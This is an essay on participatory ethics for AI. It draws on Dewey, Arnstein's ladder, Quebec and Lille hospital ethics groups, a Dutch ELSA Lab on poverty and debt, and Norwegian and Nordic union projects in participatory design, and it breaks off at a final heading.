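# Participatory ethics: helping the people affected by AI systems to define problems and shape solutions

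## What participatory ethics asks of an organisation

In participatory ethics, an organisation helps the people affected by a system to examine it, argue about it, define the ethical problem and work out a response. Where the system uses artificial intelligence (AI), those people may be patients, employees, welfare claimants, parents or the users of a chatbot, and the organisation may be a hospital, a trade union, a city government or a software company. Many of these people never use the software. For example, a claimant has no login to the program that scores their application and may never learn that the score exists. The term *affected public* covers everyone who bears the consequences of an AI system, whether or not they use it.

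Most of the ideas come from American philosophy of the 1920s, fights over urban renewal in the 1960s and feminist organising in South Asia in the 1970s.

### Lists of principles and their limits

AI ethics has mostly relied instead on written principles, such as fairness, transparency and respect for privacy, which companies, governments and professional bodies expect developers to follow. *Including a Social Perspective In AI Ethics* (Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault, 2023) reports more than 130 such charters, declarations and codes. It argues that organisations often lack any structure for applying them, and that abstract principles overlook inequalities of power in the places where people use AI.

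The French philosopher David Doat (2024) raises a more basic objection in *Quelle éthique pour quelle IA ?* ("Which ethics for which AI?"). He welcomes rules and good practice for AI, but regards all codes as products of a human ability to make norms, interpret them and sometimes overturn them. He compares codes to the frames of a film, which are necessary though none of them is the film. In hard cases, where law, professional duty and custom conflict, nobody can deduce the answer from a list, so somebody has to inquire into the situation. Doat wants the people directly concerned to take part in that inquiry, including in deciding what the problem is.

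In Doat's account, the ethicist works with those who asked for help to set up the organisational, social and technical conditions in which the people affected can develop their ability to reflect, analyse, work methodically and deliberate together. The group then produces its own solution. This approach is usually called an *ethics intervention*, and Doat notes that health and social care have used it for years but AI hardly at all. His argument is philosophical, so it does not establish how often people develop these abilities or what follows when they do.

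A city benefits office might buy a screening tool that scores each new claim for how likely it is to contain an error, so that staff can check the high-scoring claims before paying. An office working from a list of principles would ask whether the tool is fair, transparent and secure, and a consultant could confirm all three without meeting a claimant. An office practising participatory ethics would bring claimants and caseworkers together, give them the documents and someone to explain them, and ask what worries them. They might say that the score bothers them less than three weeks without money during a check. A good list of principles is compatible with that worry, but an office working only from the list probably wouldn't have discovered it.

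### Dewey's public and Lippmann's doubt

The main argument for giving claimants a part in a contract between a city office and a software firm still comes from the American philosopher John Dewey. *The public and its problems* (Dewey, 1927) distinguishes private from public matters by their consequences. When two people deal with each other and the results affect only them, the matter is private. When the results affect others seriously enough that someone needs to look after them, those others form a public. One of Dewey's examples is the blood feud. A quarrel between two men was their own affair until friends and relatives joined in and it continued for generations, which gave whole families a shared interest in ending it. Dewey applied the same test to churches, trade unions and business corporations. By that test, the benefits contract is a public matter because it affects thousands of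 people besides the two parties who sign it.

Dewey also thought that new publics organise slowly, because technology changes who affects whom, while existing political institutions were built for an earlier arrangement and get in the way. On his account, people must perceive consequences before they can organise around them, and software makes this harder. A claimant who waits three weeks for money sees a slow office but not the score behind the delay.

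Two years before Dewey's book, the journalist Walter Lippmann argued in *The phantom public* (1925) that the public of democratic theory was largely a fiction. He compared the private citizen to a deaf spectator in the back row who cannot quite stay awake. As evidence of apathy, he noted that 723,000 of the 1.4 million people eligible to vote in Chicago's 1923 mayoral election did so. But his main argument was that people lack the time to follow public affairs. These were his chief interest and took up most of his time, yet he still could not form an opinion worth having on every question, so he thought someone with a living to earn and children to raise had no chance. He did not expect schools to help, because the problems change faster than teachers can grasp them, let alone teach them.

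In his reply, in *The Problem of Method*, the last chapter of his book, Dewey conceded that investigation is work for experts and that the many need only be able to judge how the experts' findings bear on common concerns. But he argued that experts who become a class apart lose their knowledge of the needs they are supposed to serve. The person wearing the shoe knows that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to mend it. Dewey also thought that judgement depends heavily on the information and habits people have around them. A mechanic of the 1920s, for example, could talk about ohms and amperes as Isaac Newton could not. Dewey argued that nobody can tell how well ordinary people would judge until open inquiry replaces secrecy and propaganda.

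Lippmann's objection is much weaker when the task is small. He was attacking the ideal of a citizen competent in everything, and twenty claimants who spend six evenings on one screening tool need far less competence than that. His objection still partly applies, because the people with most at stake in a benefits decision may have the least time to spare for those evenings.

Dewey's shoe analogy also needs amending, because people need some help with evidence even to find out where the shoe pinches. A claimant can notice a delay, but only the records of thousands of claims can show that the tool picks out people from one district twice as often as people from another. Dewey also left the repair to the shoemaker, whereas Doat wants the wearers to help devise it.

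### Who counts as affected

Participatory ethics rests on an intuition that democratic theorists call the *all-affected principle*, which holds that everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim of Roman law and credit its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl had governments in mind, but many theorists now extend the principle to companies and voluntary associations, which is the version that matters for most AI. The principle appeals because people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, as Warren (2017) writes in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, and without one they are likely to be at the mercy of forces they can't control. Dahl thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also listed awkward results, such as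 when a friend in Latin America suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in United States elections.

The first practical difficulty is that an organiser has to invite participants before the decision, but who is affected depends partly on what is decided. A pensioner who owns her home has a stake in the benefits office's tool if it screens all claims, but not if it screens only housing claims. Voting on whom to invite doesn't solve this, since someone must first decide who votes. The political theorist F. G. Whelan, whom Tännsjö quotes in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, concluded more generally that democracy cannot settle who belongs to a group, because it is a method by which the group decides things.

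Robert Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom a decision might *possibly* affect, so he proposes votes, cast through representatives, for people anywhere in the world. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, accepts this as the only coherent reading but points out that a principle this wide can no longer draw the boundaries it was meant to draw. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, compares the all-affected principle with its main rival, which gives a say to all those *subjected* to a decision, and concludes that neither works for every case.

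An organisation can use a rougher test. Fung and Gray describe a modest use of the principle as a tripwire: if a decision harms someone's important interests and that person has no influence over it, there is reason to investigate. The benefits office might begin with current claimants and caseworkers, ask them who is missing, and then look for people who gave up on applying. The list stays provisional, and whoever draws it up has a good deal of power over what the group will find.

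### How much power participants get

An organisation can invite people to take part and still give them little say in what is decided. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a United States programme for rebuilding poor neighbourhoods, and had seen many meetings that changed nothing. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranked eight forms of participation by how much power citizens had over the outcome.

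| Rung | What happens | Arnstein's grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Residents govern the programme and negotiate the terms on which outsiders may change it | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizens hold a clear majority of seats, or a veto, over a particular plan | Citizen power |
| 6. Partnership | Citizens and officials share decisions under rules that neither side can change alone | Citizen power |
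| 5. Placation | Citizens give advice or hold a few seats; officials keep the right to decide | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions and guarantee nothing about using them | Tokenism |
| 3. Informing | Officials tell citizens what is planned, often late and with no channel for reply | Tokenism |
| 2. Therapy | Organisers set out to cure the participants' attitudes instead of the problem | Non-participation |
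| 1. Manipulation | Officials seat citizens on powerless committees to engineer their support | Non-participation |

The lower rungs correspond roughly to what critics of AI projects call *participation-washing*, using participation to make a decision look legitimate without giving participants influence over it. Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder was a simplification, writing that real programmes might need 150 rungs and that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc.

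Arnstein's account of Philadelphia shows how residents reached the sixth rung. They refused to endorse the city's application for Model Cities money, rewrote the part about their own role, and won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and the right to review every plan before it reached the city council. They also got more than $20,000 a month, part of which paid for their own planners and organisers. She thought independent technical help of this kind was essential to real bargaining. Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared power to any significant degree, and in all but one of those, angry residents had forced the city to do so.

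People affected by a system need a say in defining the problem as well as power over the outcome, as one of Arnstein's own examples suggests. Planners in Denver had decided that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers were overcharging them. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The two sides agreed to drop the education programme and create credit institutions instead. Arnstein places this example under consultation, the fourth rung of her ladder, yet the residents had changed how the planners understood the problem. For AI, the equivalent step is *problem formulation*, the choice of what a system is for, what it predicts and what counts as success. For example, the records a benefits office uses to predict overpayments might also help it find people who receive less than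 the law allows them. If the office buys an overpayment detector before it first meets the people affected, it has already chosen which problem to work on.

### Three meanings of empowerment

Doat says participants should gain "empowerment", a word people use for very different things. Marie-Hélène Bacqué and Carole Biewener distinguish three meanings, summarised by Aiguier and Loute (2016) in *L'intervention éthique en santé*. In the radical meaning, people become conscious of unequal power and act to change it. The social-liberal meaning stresses individuals' ability to make choices. In the neoliberal meaning, people learn to manage their own lives rationally, with little attention to social justice, and empowerment easily turns into an order to take charge of yourself.

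The word's use has shifted between these meanings. In *Le féminisme et les politiques d’empowerment dans le développement international*, Biewener and Bacqué describe how feminists in South Asian community groups adopted it in the mid-1970s, in opposition to welfare programmes that treated women as beneficiaries. By 2007 the World Bank was promoting women's empowerment through land, credit and jobs as good for the economy.

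The benefits office could claim to empower claimants in any of the three ways. It could teach them to fill in forms in ways that avoid a high score, which is the neoliberal version. It could give everyone the tool flags an explanation and the option of a human review. Or it could help claimants to organise and challenge the city's reasons for looking for overpayments at all, though few offices would choose to do this.

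Bacqué and Biewener also separate three dimensions of empowerment: the individual (a person's critical awareness and ability to act), the organisational (the conditions for acting together) and the institutional (changes to society's wider structures). Aiguier and Loute want all three at once, because training only individuals shifts responsibility for an organisational problem from the organisation to them. A workable definition of empowerment is a gain in people's real ability to understand and change a situation that concerns them, so a claimant who understands the score but can do nothing about it is only partly empowered.

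### Analysing and deliberating

Arnstein noticed that surveys kept finding that poor mothers wanted small playgrounds above all. She pointed out that most of the women had answered without knowing what other options they had, and might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free health insurance was possible. The surveyors had done nothing to inform them. Two separate abilities matter here. *Analytical capacity* is the ability to understand how a system works, question its data and assumptions, and judge evidence about it. *Deliberative capacity* is the ability to exchange reasons with others, weigh values and reach a considered judgement together.

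At the imaginary benefits office, a group of claimants and caseworkers learns that the tool flagged 1,000 claims last year and that checks found errors in 200 of them. Some useful questions are analytical. How many errors would staff have found in 1,000 claims picked at random? If the answer is 150, the tool adds little. What did the vendor count as an error, and did that include a missing signature? Was the tool built from records of past checks, and did staff in those years mostly check two districts? If so, its flags may reflect where staff used to look. Asking these questions doesn't require writing code, only something close to the modest competence Dewey had in mind.

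Other questions remain even when the members have all the figures. Eight hundred people with nothing wrong in their claims waited three weeks for their money. Is that delay acceptable if it helps the office find 200 errors? Does the answer change if half of those errors had underpaid the claimant? Should the office ever hold up payment to a family with no savings? To answer these questions, the members have to give each other reasons, listen to the caseworker who fears the next newspaper story about waste, and reach a judgement they are prepared to defend.

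A group can be good at analysis but poor at deliberation, in which case it produces a competent audit and leaves a manager to decide what happens to the 800. If its strengths are the other way round, it may argue very carefully about figures that the vendor chose.

### Four kinds of change

When organisers report that participation worked, they may mean any of four things. The participants may know more, reason better together or feel more able to act. The system's design may have changed, for instance in the data it uses or the score that triggers a check. The organisation may have decided to delay the system, restrict its use or cancel the contract. Or people's lives may have changed, with fewer pointless checks and quicker payments.

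One of these can easily happen without the others. Claimants can leave a workshop well informed while the tool keeps running unchanged. The vendor can adjust the threshold on the group's advice even though the office should never have bought the tool. The office can cancel the contract, and caseworkers can go back to picking out the same families by hunch.

Each kind of effect also needs its own evidence. Interviews after a workshop can support only claims about the participants. A claim about design requires comparing the system before and after they took part, and a reason to think they caused the difference. Changes in people's lives are the hardest to establish, because an evaluator has to follow claimants who never attended a meeting and estimate how they would have fared if the meetings had not been held.

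## Hospital ethics groups that analyse their own problems

Researchers at the Catholic University of Lille in France and at several universities in Quebec developed the ethics intervention that Doat wants to bring to AI. In a hospital, the participants are usually nurses, doctors and managers, who examine a problem from their own work.

Aiguier and Loute, who run such interventions from Lille, trace the interest in empowerment partly to chronic illness. Chronically ill patients do much of their treatment at home, so they need to learn to manage their illness, and staff need to know how they live with it. French law moved in the same direction in 2002, when it gave patients a right to share in medical decisions as well as consent to them. Care teams also began to want more from ethicists than moral commentary and guides to good practice. They often asked for help working out what was wrong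 in a particular situation so that they could act.

In Quebec the main contrast was with compliance, in which an organisation writes rules and expects staff to follow them. In *L’éthique appliquée, en théorie et en pratique*, the philosopher Bégin (2013) calls one common version, teaching the rules and stressing the penalties, remarkably ineffective, though he gives no figures. His institute at Université Laval wants staff to ask what each rule is for and use judgement in applying it. They aren't free to ignore the rules, since a public hospital's rules usually have some claim to legitimacy. But a nurse who understands why patients' privacy matters can better decide what to tell a worried daughter on the phone.

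### An inquiry and the abilities it needs

Aiguier and Loute take their idea of ethics from Dewey, who rejected the view that ethics is a set of ready-made rules. An inquiry begins when something at work is going badly. The people involved must first establish what the problem is, and then they try out a response together.

A group needs four abilities to analyse its own problems, according to a 2015 book by Bégin and colleagues on which Aiguier and Loute draw. Its members need the analytical capacity to understand the setting that produced the problem, and the deliberative capacity to agree through dialogue on what they want to achieve and why. They must also be able to find the resources they need, inside and outside the group, and to question their own attitudes, roles and values. A group absorbed in discussion can easily neglect the more practical work of finding resources.

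Marin, Meudec and colleagues (2023), in *La recherche en éthique organisationnelle en santé et services sociaux*, quote a related definition by Lacroix, Marchildon and Bégin (2017), who describe competence as the ability to act in a situation by deliberately using internal and external resources. Internal resources include the will to act, independence, and skills such as spotting an ethical issue or giving reasons for a decision. External resources include laws, rules, values and other people's expectations. By this definition, a thoughtful nurse is not fully competent in ethics unless she also knows the rules and acts on her doubts.

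### Legault's procedure on a hospital ward

Georges Legault, a philosopher at the Université de Sherbrooke, gave these discussions a fixed order. Boisvert, Legault and colleagues (2003) explain it in four phases for managers in Quebec's civil service in *Raisonnement éthique dans un contexte de marge de manœuvre accrue*. A manager can go through the phases alone and explain the decision at the end, whereas group members talk to each other throughout.

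Imagine a ward with 30 beds, where nurses check every patient every four hours at night. The hospital's managers want the ward to adopt a model that ranks patients by their risk of suddenly getting worse. Nurses would check the top six patients every two hours and the other 24 every six hours. This would reduce the number of checks in a twelve-hour night from 90 to 84. The ward's ethics group consists of four nurses, two doctors, a former patient and a current patient's daughter.

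**Becoming aware of the situation.** The members first collect the facts and name everyone the decision affects. They state the dilemma as a choice of action, in this case whether to adopt the ranking or refuse it. Each member also says honestly which answer seemed right at first. Boisvert and colleagues include this step so that people notice when they start reading the facts to suit their first answer, and can see at the end whether the discussion changed their minds. On this ward, both doctors at first favour adopting the ranking, and everyone else favours refusing it.

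Next, the members list the good and bad consequences of each choice for each group of people, and estimate how likely each consequence is. The daughter asks why her father, who is in constant pain, ranks 27th. The developer trained the model on past transfers to intensive care. Her father has agreed with his doctors that he will not go to intensive care. Patients like him were almost never transferred, so the model gives them low scores however ill they are. Under the managers' plan he would see a nurse every six hours. Finally, the group lists the written norms that apply, such as the hospital's rules on observing patients, and the unwritten ones, such as the custom that the night nurse looks in on everybody.

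**Clarifying the values in conflict.** The members now say how the situation makes them feel, because feelings can point to values that nobody has named yet. One nurse is afraid of being blamed if a patient ranked 20th collapses. The daughter is angry that a number could decide how often anyone visits her father. The group connects these feelings, the consequences and the norms to values, then narrows them down to the main conflict, which here is between rescuing the patients in most danger and giving everyone regular attention.

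**Making a reasonable decision.** The group decides which value has priority and gives reasons that the people who lose out could understand. It then looks for a way to serve that value while giving up as little as possible of the others. The ward puts rescue first, because nobody can undo a missed collapse. But it still checks everyone every four hours and uses the ranking only to add checks for the top six. Any nurse may move a patient up the list, and patients like the daughter's father get extra visits of their own. This brings the night's total to at least 108 checks, so the plan needs more staff.

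**Establishing a dialogue.** The members explain the decision to the night staff, managers and patients who were not in the room, and consider whether it could win general agreement. For Boisvert and colleagues, a group's decision is legitimate if everyone can accept the reasons for it. This demanding standard can tempt people to agree too soon. Ngou Milama (2008), in *Analyse des valeurs communicationnelles sous-jacentes aux procédures de délibérations éthiques*, warns of groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for bad group decisions that result when members avoid dissent. Two nurses might give in to the doctors because they have to work together the next day. The first answers help to show that the nurses have changed their minds, so someone can ask them why.

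Boisvert and colleagues admit that the procedure takes a lot of time, energy and goodwill. It also works better when people already know roughly what the problem is. Their companion volume of practice cases includes one such problem, in which a manager must decide what to do about a good employee who looks up recipes for a cooking club during working hours. But a ward that begins by asking whether to adopt or refuse a ranking has already accepted its managers' view that a ranking would solve some problem.

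### The ethicist as a third party

In the Lille approach, the ethicist helps the group to reopen that question. Aiguier and Loute call this role *tercéisation*, roughly "acting as a third party", a term they borrow from Xhauflair and Pichault (2012). The ethicist organises the members' reflection on their own work but does not act as an expert, because doing so may discourage the others from committing to the inquiry.

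Xhauflair (2013) divides this role into cognitive, political and practical tasks. The cognitive task is to suggest other explanations for the problem, so that people see more options. On the ward, the ethicist might propose reviewing the records of the last ten patients who suddenly got worse. If nurses noticed eight of them promptly but then waited forty minutes for a doctor, a better ranking would help very little.

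The political task is to change people's roles and how they deal with each other. The night nurses could present those records while the doctors listen, and the group could ask that nurses be allowed to call the intensive care team directly. The practical task is to get the group to try something, such as using the ranking on half the beds for two weeks and counting the emergencies that nurses caught late.

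An ethicist who offers no verdict can still strongly influence the result, for example by choosing which records to look at. Bégin describes a more open role, the "engaged participant", who works alongside citizens and decision-makers and may argue for a particular solution. That argument has to persuade people, just as anyone else's does. Bégin also thinks ethicists need to learn how a technology works, or bring in people who know, before they advise on it. His version seems better suited to AI, because if the ethicist says nothing about the model's weaknesses, the only expert the group hears from may be the company selling it.

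### Which groups last

There is little evidence that such groups achieve much. Aiguier and Loute cite a study by Cobbaut (2004) of how ethics became established in the Catholic University of Lille's hospitals. The clinical ethics groups that lasted were those that brought several departments together to solve problems. These groups also tried to start new practices, rather than only discussing difficult choices.

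Aiguier and Loute do not say how many groups there were or how long they lasted. Survival is also a weak measure of success, because a group can meet for years without improving any patient's care. And departments that already get on well may find it easier both to keep a group going and to solve problems, so the shared problem-solving may not have caused the groups to last. Organisers could still reasonably start by looking for a problem that several departments want to solve.

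Marin and colleagues describe a much larger effort. In 2015 Quebec merged most of its 182 health and social care institutions into a few very large ones, leaving 34 in all. One of the merged institutions, in the Chaudière-Appalaches region, had to combine hospitals, rehabilitation services, residential homes and youth services, each with its own habits and values. By 2019 it had set up an ethics office and committees, agreed on a list of values with representatives from across the organisation, published a guide to those values and surveyed staff about them. In 2020 it added a research programme, partly to develop and evaluate ethics interventions. The first four years show that a big health organisation can build the structure for this work, but not that its staff now reason better or that its patients are better off.

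### Patients, power and the risks of speaking openly

Aiguier and Loute raise several doubts about their own practice, and acknowledge that patients are still seldom present. This is a serious gap for participatory ethics, since a ranking also affects nurses but only patients can die from its mistakes. A group of staff alone might never have asked why the daughter's father ranked 27th.

They also wonder whether Dewey's followers are too optimistic about conflicts of power. People who share a problem do not always want the same solution, and hospital departments compete for money and influence. In some of their own interventions, the group could not overcome these tensions, and the subject of the inquiry had to change. This may be the only way to keep people talking, but groups that change the subject whenever a conflict becomes serious will tend to avoid questions such as who decides how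 many nurses work at night.

Speaking openly carries risks as well. In a shared inquiry, people have to reveal what they know, how they manage and where they struggle. A nurse who admits that she sometimes skips the four o'clock check tells the group something important, but also gives her manager a reason to discipline her. A promise that managers will not use the discussions against anyone would help if she trusted it. Aiguier and Loute add that some collaborative methods, such as comparing teams' results (benchmarking), can turn colleagues into rivals.

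Aiguier and Loute connect the danger of shifting an organisation's problems onto individuals with the *learning organisation*, a management model in which individuals and the organisation learn from each other. Critics of this model argue that it mainly serves the organisation and puts employees under pressure to adapt to poor working conditions.

Bégin gives an example of this danger. After part of Quebec's road network collapsed and killed several people, the province's professional body for engineers asked his team how to prevent another such accident. The team thought that reminding engineers of their duty to protect the public would not be enough. It suggested that the organisation of the work, the relations between firms and the organisations' cultures had made it almost impossible for engineers to exercise professional judgement. It therefore advised the professional body to put much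 of its effort into how organisations are designed. Bégin presents this explanation as a set of hypotheses, but it fits his wider experience that an organisation's rules and routines soon limit what training individuals can achieve.

Aiguier and Loute propose the *organisation capacitante*, or enabling organisation, which gives its members the means to act as well as the skills. They base it on the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which looks at what people are really able to do. An employee has to want to act, know how to act and be in a position to act. Resources help only if people can turn them into action. Sending every nurse on a course about risk models would achieve little if they couldn't leave the ward to attend the ethics group, or if nobody carried out its decisions.

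On the imaginary ward, the nurses gain some real control over how they use the model only if the hospital pays for the extra checks. If it refuses, the checks they designed will only add to their work.

This answers the worry about blaming individuals, at least in principle. It helps less with patients' absence and conflicts of power, because managers still decide how much to enable and can change their minds. Aiguier and Loute also leave open whether a group can keep going without an outside ethicist.

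### A Dutch lab on poverty and debt

Researchers in the Netherlands have tried a similar approach with AI, also in Dewey's pragmatist tradition. They work in an *ELSA Lab*, named for the ethical, legal and societal aspects of a technology. *Over-Researched and Under-Resourced*, by Van Iersel, Storbeck and colleagues, describes the ELSA approach as assessing technology in advance, in close collaboration with many parts of society. The Netherlands had 22 such labs by September 2023, according to the map in *Magazine ELSA Labs* (2023), published by the Dutch AI coalition (NL AIC).

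Maastricht University's *UM scientists search for solutions to poverty and debt* reports that the lab on poverty and debt is based in Heerlen, one of the country's poorest municipalities, and began with €800,000 from the Ministry of the Interior. The lab's founders included universities, the municipality, a pension company, a credit bank, Statistics Netherlands, the tax authority and the national police. NL AIC's *What social challenges in AI are being worked on?* adds that a special team works out how members of the public should take part in each project.

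Juhasz, Gianni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating many voices*, call the lab's method *ELSA-by-design*. They object to general principles partly because these leave room for ethics-washing, in which an organisation uses ethical language to look responsible. More context-sensitive methods exist, but few organisations use them. The lab therefore treats ethics as a series of experiments within its own projects, which it revises as it goes.

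Dutch municipalities receive a notice when residents fall behind on their rent, energy or water bills, and they have a legal duty to help. Maastricht University's *ELSA Lab uses artificial intelligence to combat poverty and debt* describes a plan to use AI to find out whether officials should step in after one month or three, and whether a text message, a phone call or a home visit works best. Officials would be free to ignore the advice.

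The lab has also looked for ways to explain the technology. *Hoe AI vroegsignalering makkelijker maakt*, a presentation by van Soest (2024), includes a whispering game in which a group works out its average age through one round of addition and one of subtraction. In games of this kind, each player usually adds a secret number to their age and subtracts it later, so the group gets the correct total without anyone revealing their age. Players learn in a few minutes how organisations can calculate something from private data without seeing each person's record.

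The lab is developing two virtual-reality experiences for policymakers, in which a family faces a car repair, a school trip and a bailiff's letter with no money to pay for them. Officials who tested the experiences felt the family's stress and panic. They also noticed how quickly they thought of solutions, because they knew rules that the family did not know. Maastricht University's *HIP makes government communication more human* describes another project, a tool that makes official letters easier to understand while keeping them legally valid.

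*Navigating many voices* mentions challenges that the lab has faced in putting the method into practice, and the lab's results so far are modest. Lisa Brüggen, one of the lab's leaders, says it is unrealistic to expect an impact after only two years. As an interim success, she points out that more public agencies and municipalities now ask the lab for help, but this is little evidence of how the lab's work affects residents.

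It is also unclear how much residents can decide. The university says that the lab involves them early, to take account of their needs and to ensure that society accepts the solutions. It gives no example of residents changing what a system is for, and Arnstein would have been wary of participation intended partly to win acceptance. One of the researchers, Cassy Juhasz, grew up in Heerlen and has lived with poverty and debt. Her experience is useful to the lab, but it does not give other residents a vote. The virtual-reality project may make officials more sympathetic, but they still write the policy.

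Aiguier and Loute's worry about exposure also applies here. A resident who explains how she decides which bills to leave unpaid would be helping a partnership that includes a credit bank, the tax authority and the police. She might reasonably keep quiet unless she knew who would hear what she said.

*ELSA Labs for responsible AI* argues that some methods for such work change the design of AI systems but tend to overlook power, while others produce good discussions that rarely affect the design. It argues that ELSA Labs can avoid both problems. The debt project would be a good place to try, because the lab could still act on what residents tell it. If residents say that a home visit after one missed rent payment would frighten them, the researchers can change the advice before any official follows it.

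## Norwegian unions and German works councils

Hospital managers and Dutch public agencies can ignore what participants tell them, but trade unions are in a stronger position because they have their own members, money and officials, and employers have to negotiate with them. In the early 1970s a Norwegian metalworkers' union used these advantages to study the new computer systems for planning its members' work. Its project began the tradition of *participatory design*, in which the people who will use a system help to design it. The systems did not use AI, but they raised a similar problem because management's experts understood them and the workers did not.

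### A union's own research

Kristen Nygaard and Ole-Johan Dahl designed the programming language Simula at the Norwegian Computing Center, a research institute in Oslo. From 1965, analysts in Norway and Sweden used it to plan factories and organisations. In *How many basic choices do we really make?*, Nygaard recalls realising that analyses done with Simula would affect how hard people worked, at what pace and with whom, usually for the worse. He wanted analysts to work out the best use of labour and equipment twice, once by the managers' objectives and once by the employees', and to show both answers to both sides. The companies using Simula did not take this seriously, so in 1967 he turned to the unions.

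The unions' training school had just decided to invite him to lecture. A discussion group followed, with members from engineering works, chemical plants, hotels and offices. They decided against teaching union members what programmers and managers learn, because they thought such courses took management's goals for granted and that workers who accepted them uncritically would be brainwashing themselves. Nobody had yet described computing from the workers' side, so the group concluded that researchers would have to do it.

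The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union took up the idea at its 1970 congress and applied for public research money. According to Elgsaas and Hegna (2009), in *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions*, the committee that handled the application met in the offices of the industry's employers' association. The association tried to move the project from the "radical researchers" in Oslo to an institute in Trondheim with which it was more comfortable. The union refused, and work began in Oslo in January 1971.

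*The Trade Unions* (Nygaard and Bergo, 1975) describes the project as the first major research project in Norway that a union ran without employers taking part. The employers still let the researchers see all the information about the planning systems at four factories. Nygaard thinks they agreed because Norwegian unions, to which about 80% of workers belonged, were strong and interested in sharing responsibility for company policy.

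### The plan that Nygaard dropped

Under the first plan, the researchers would examine the systems in the four factories, ask union members what they wanted from them, and look for possible improvements. They would then write guidelines for designers and unions. The steering committee, the local unions and the national board all liked the plan.

Over the summer of 1971 Nygaard became uneasy about the plan. It would produce reports, and two researchers would learn a great deal on the members' behalf, but the members themselves would learn little. Asking members what they wanted would be of limited use until they had learned more. Arnstein had made much the same complaint about the playground surveys. The reports would also give the local unions no strategy for acting on them.

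That autumn the researchers asked the steering committee to change the plan completely. They proposed to count as results only the actions that the union took, locally or nationally, because of the project. A report would be useful only if it led to such an action. The researchers insisted on a vote, and the committee approved the definition unanimously.

The researchers then wrote a textbook on planning, control and data processing, finished in May 1972. From that summer, about 30 union members at each factory met in groups of six to eight. They chose their own topics, with the researchers as consultants, and wrote much of the reports themselves. They presented the reports to the other members, and the local union made important decisions through its usual procedures.

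At Hydraulikk in Brattvåg, the members wrote an action programme for the union's dealings with the company. Those at the Kongsberg arms factory evaluated a new control system. Those at NEBB, an engineering firm in Oslo, studied control systems and working conditions, and those at the Øglænd bicycle factory assessed the planning of a new production building. Nygaard reports that one local union, probably Kongsberg's, got several important changes made to a production control system, though he does not say what they were. His account is the best evidence that the project changed a system's design, but he led the project.

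The evidence that members learned to analyse their workplaces is better, because they left written work behind. By spring 1973 the project had produced eight reports with help from about 120 people, including some union officials and researchers.

### Data agreements and a law

The tyre maker Viking-Askim wanted a new computer system to control production, and its local union asked Nygaard for help negotiating. The resulting agreement gave employees a right to information and a part in designing, introducing and using such systems. Elgsaas and Hegna call it the world's first data agreement and date it to 1974, while Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1995), in *User Participation and Democracy*, put it in 1973.

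In 1975 the national federations of unions and employers signed a similar agreement for their members. It allowed local unions to elect *data shop stewards*, workplace representatives who specialised in computer systems. Norway had about 2,000 of them when Nygaard wrote his account. He thought the project's main result was a process that could continue without outside researchers or project money. The hospital groups, by contrast, might not have lasted without an outside ethicist.

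The Working Environment Act of 1977 extended these rights to all Norwegian enterprises. Under section 12, employers had to keep workers and their representatives informed about planning systems and any changes to them. Employers also had to train workers to understand the systems and let workers take part in designing them.

Elgsaas and Hegna regard this provision as a direct result of the metalworkers' project. Elgsaas sat on the project's steering committee, so he had some reason to think well of it, but the claim is plausible because Torbjørn Berntsen, who led parliament's work on the bill, had once led a local metalworkers' union and was close to people involved in the project. Bjerknes and Bratteteig instead connect the Act to earlier experiments in industrial democracy, which the union and employers' federations ran together. The project and the experiments probably both contributed,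 though a Labour government with close ties to the unions might have passed something similar without either.

Elgsaas and Hegna go further and give the unions and section 12 much of the credit for the fairly peaceful arrival of computers in Norwegian workplaces, but they don't compare Norway with countries that lacked such a law. Even if they are right, peaceful change can leave people with duller or more closely supervised jobs.

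### DEMOS and UTOPIA

Researchers and unions in Sweden and Denmark soon started their own projects. The Swedish project DEMOS (1975–1979) assumed that employers would use computers to reduce the skill in people's jobs, and that workers and employers had a basic conflict of interest that cooperation could not remove. It therefore proposed a model for negotiating over new systems.

This strategy became known as the *collective resource approach*. *The Collective Resource Approach* (Kraft and Bansler, 1992) explains that when managers invite a few employees to join a project group, those employees can become "hostages" who are present for every decision without having any influence. Under this approach, the union therefore sets up its own study group alongside the official one. This group does research, with outside consultants if necessary, and gives the union's negotiators proposals that the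 other members support.

Even a union that bargains well can choose only from the systems on sale. The UTOPIA project (1981–1984) tried to widen that choice by designing a new system. Sjögren and Sundblad recall in *Co-operative Design* that the Nordic graphic workers' unions initiated the project. Researchers worked with skilled graphic workers on a computer system for laying out newspaper pages and processing images.

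At first the researchers described the work in diagrams and other formal notations, which the graphic workers found too abstract. They had more success with mock-ups, using paper boxes for the mouse and laser printer and large drawings for the screen. A graphic worker could then act out the steps of making up a page and show the designers skills that are hard to put into words.

The design had little practical success. According to Kraft and Bansler, the Swedish state-owned publisher Liber developed a pilot version, which the newspaper *Aftonbladet* bought. UTOPIA's members had also designed a more democratic way of organising the work, but *Aftonbladet*'s managers refused to adopt it and the journalists' union opposed it. Bjerknes and Bratteteig add that Liber ran short of money before it had finished a commercial product, and that some newspapers tested the system but never put it to real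 use.

Bjerknes and Bratteteig also criticise UTOPIA for serving one group of workers at the expense of others. Newspapers employed typists, most of them women, to key in articles that journalists had written on typewriters. New technology threatened these jobs, and the typists could have benefited by taking over some of the graphic workers' tasks. The work agreements that UTOPIA approved barely reflect this idea. A union gives its members a say, but the people affected usually include some who belong to a different union or to none.

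### How much changed at work

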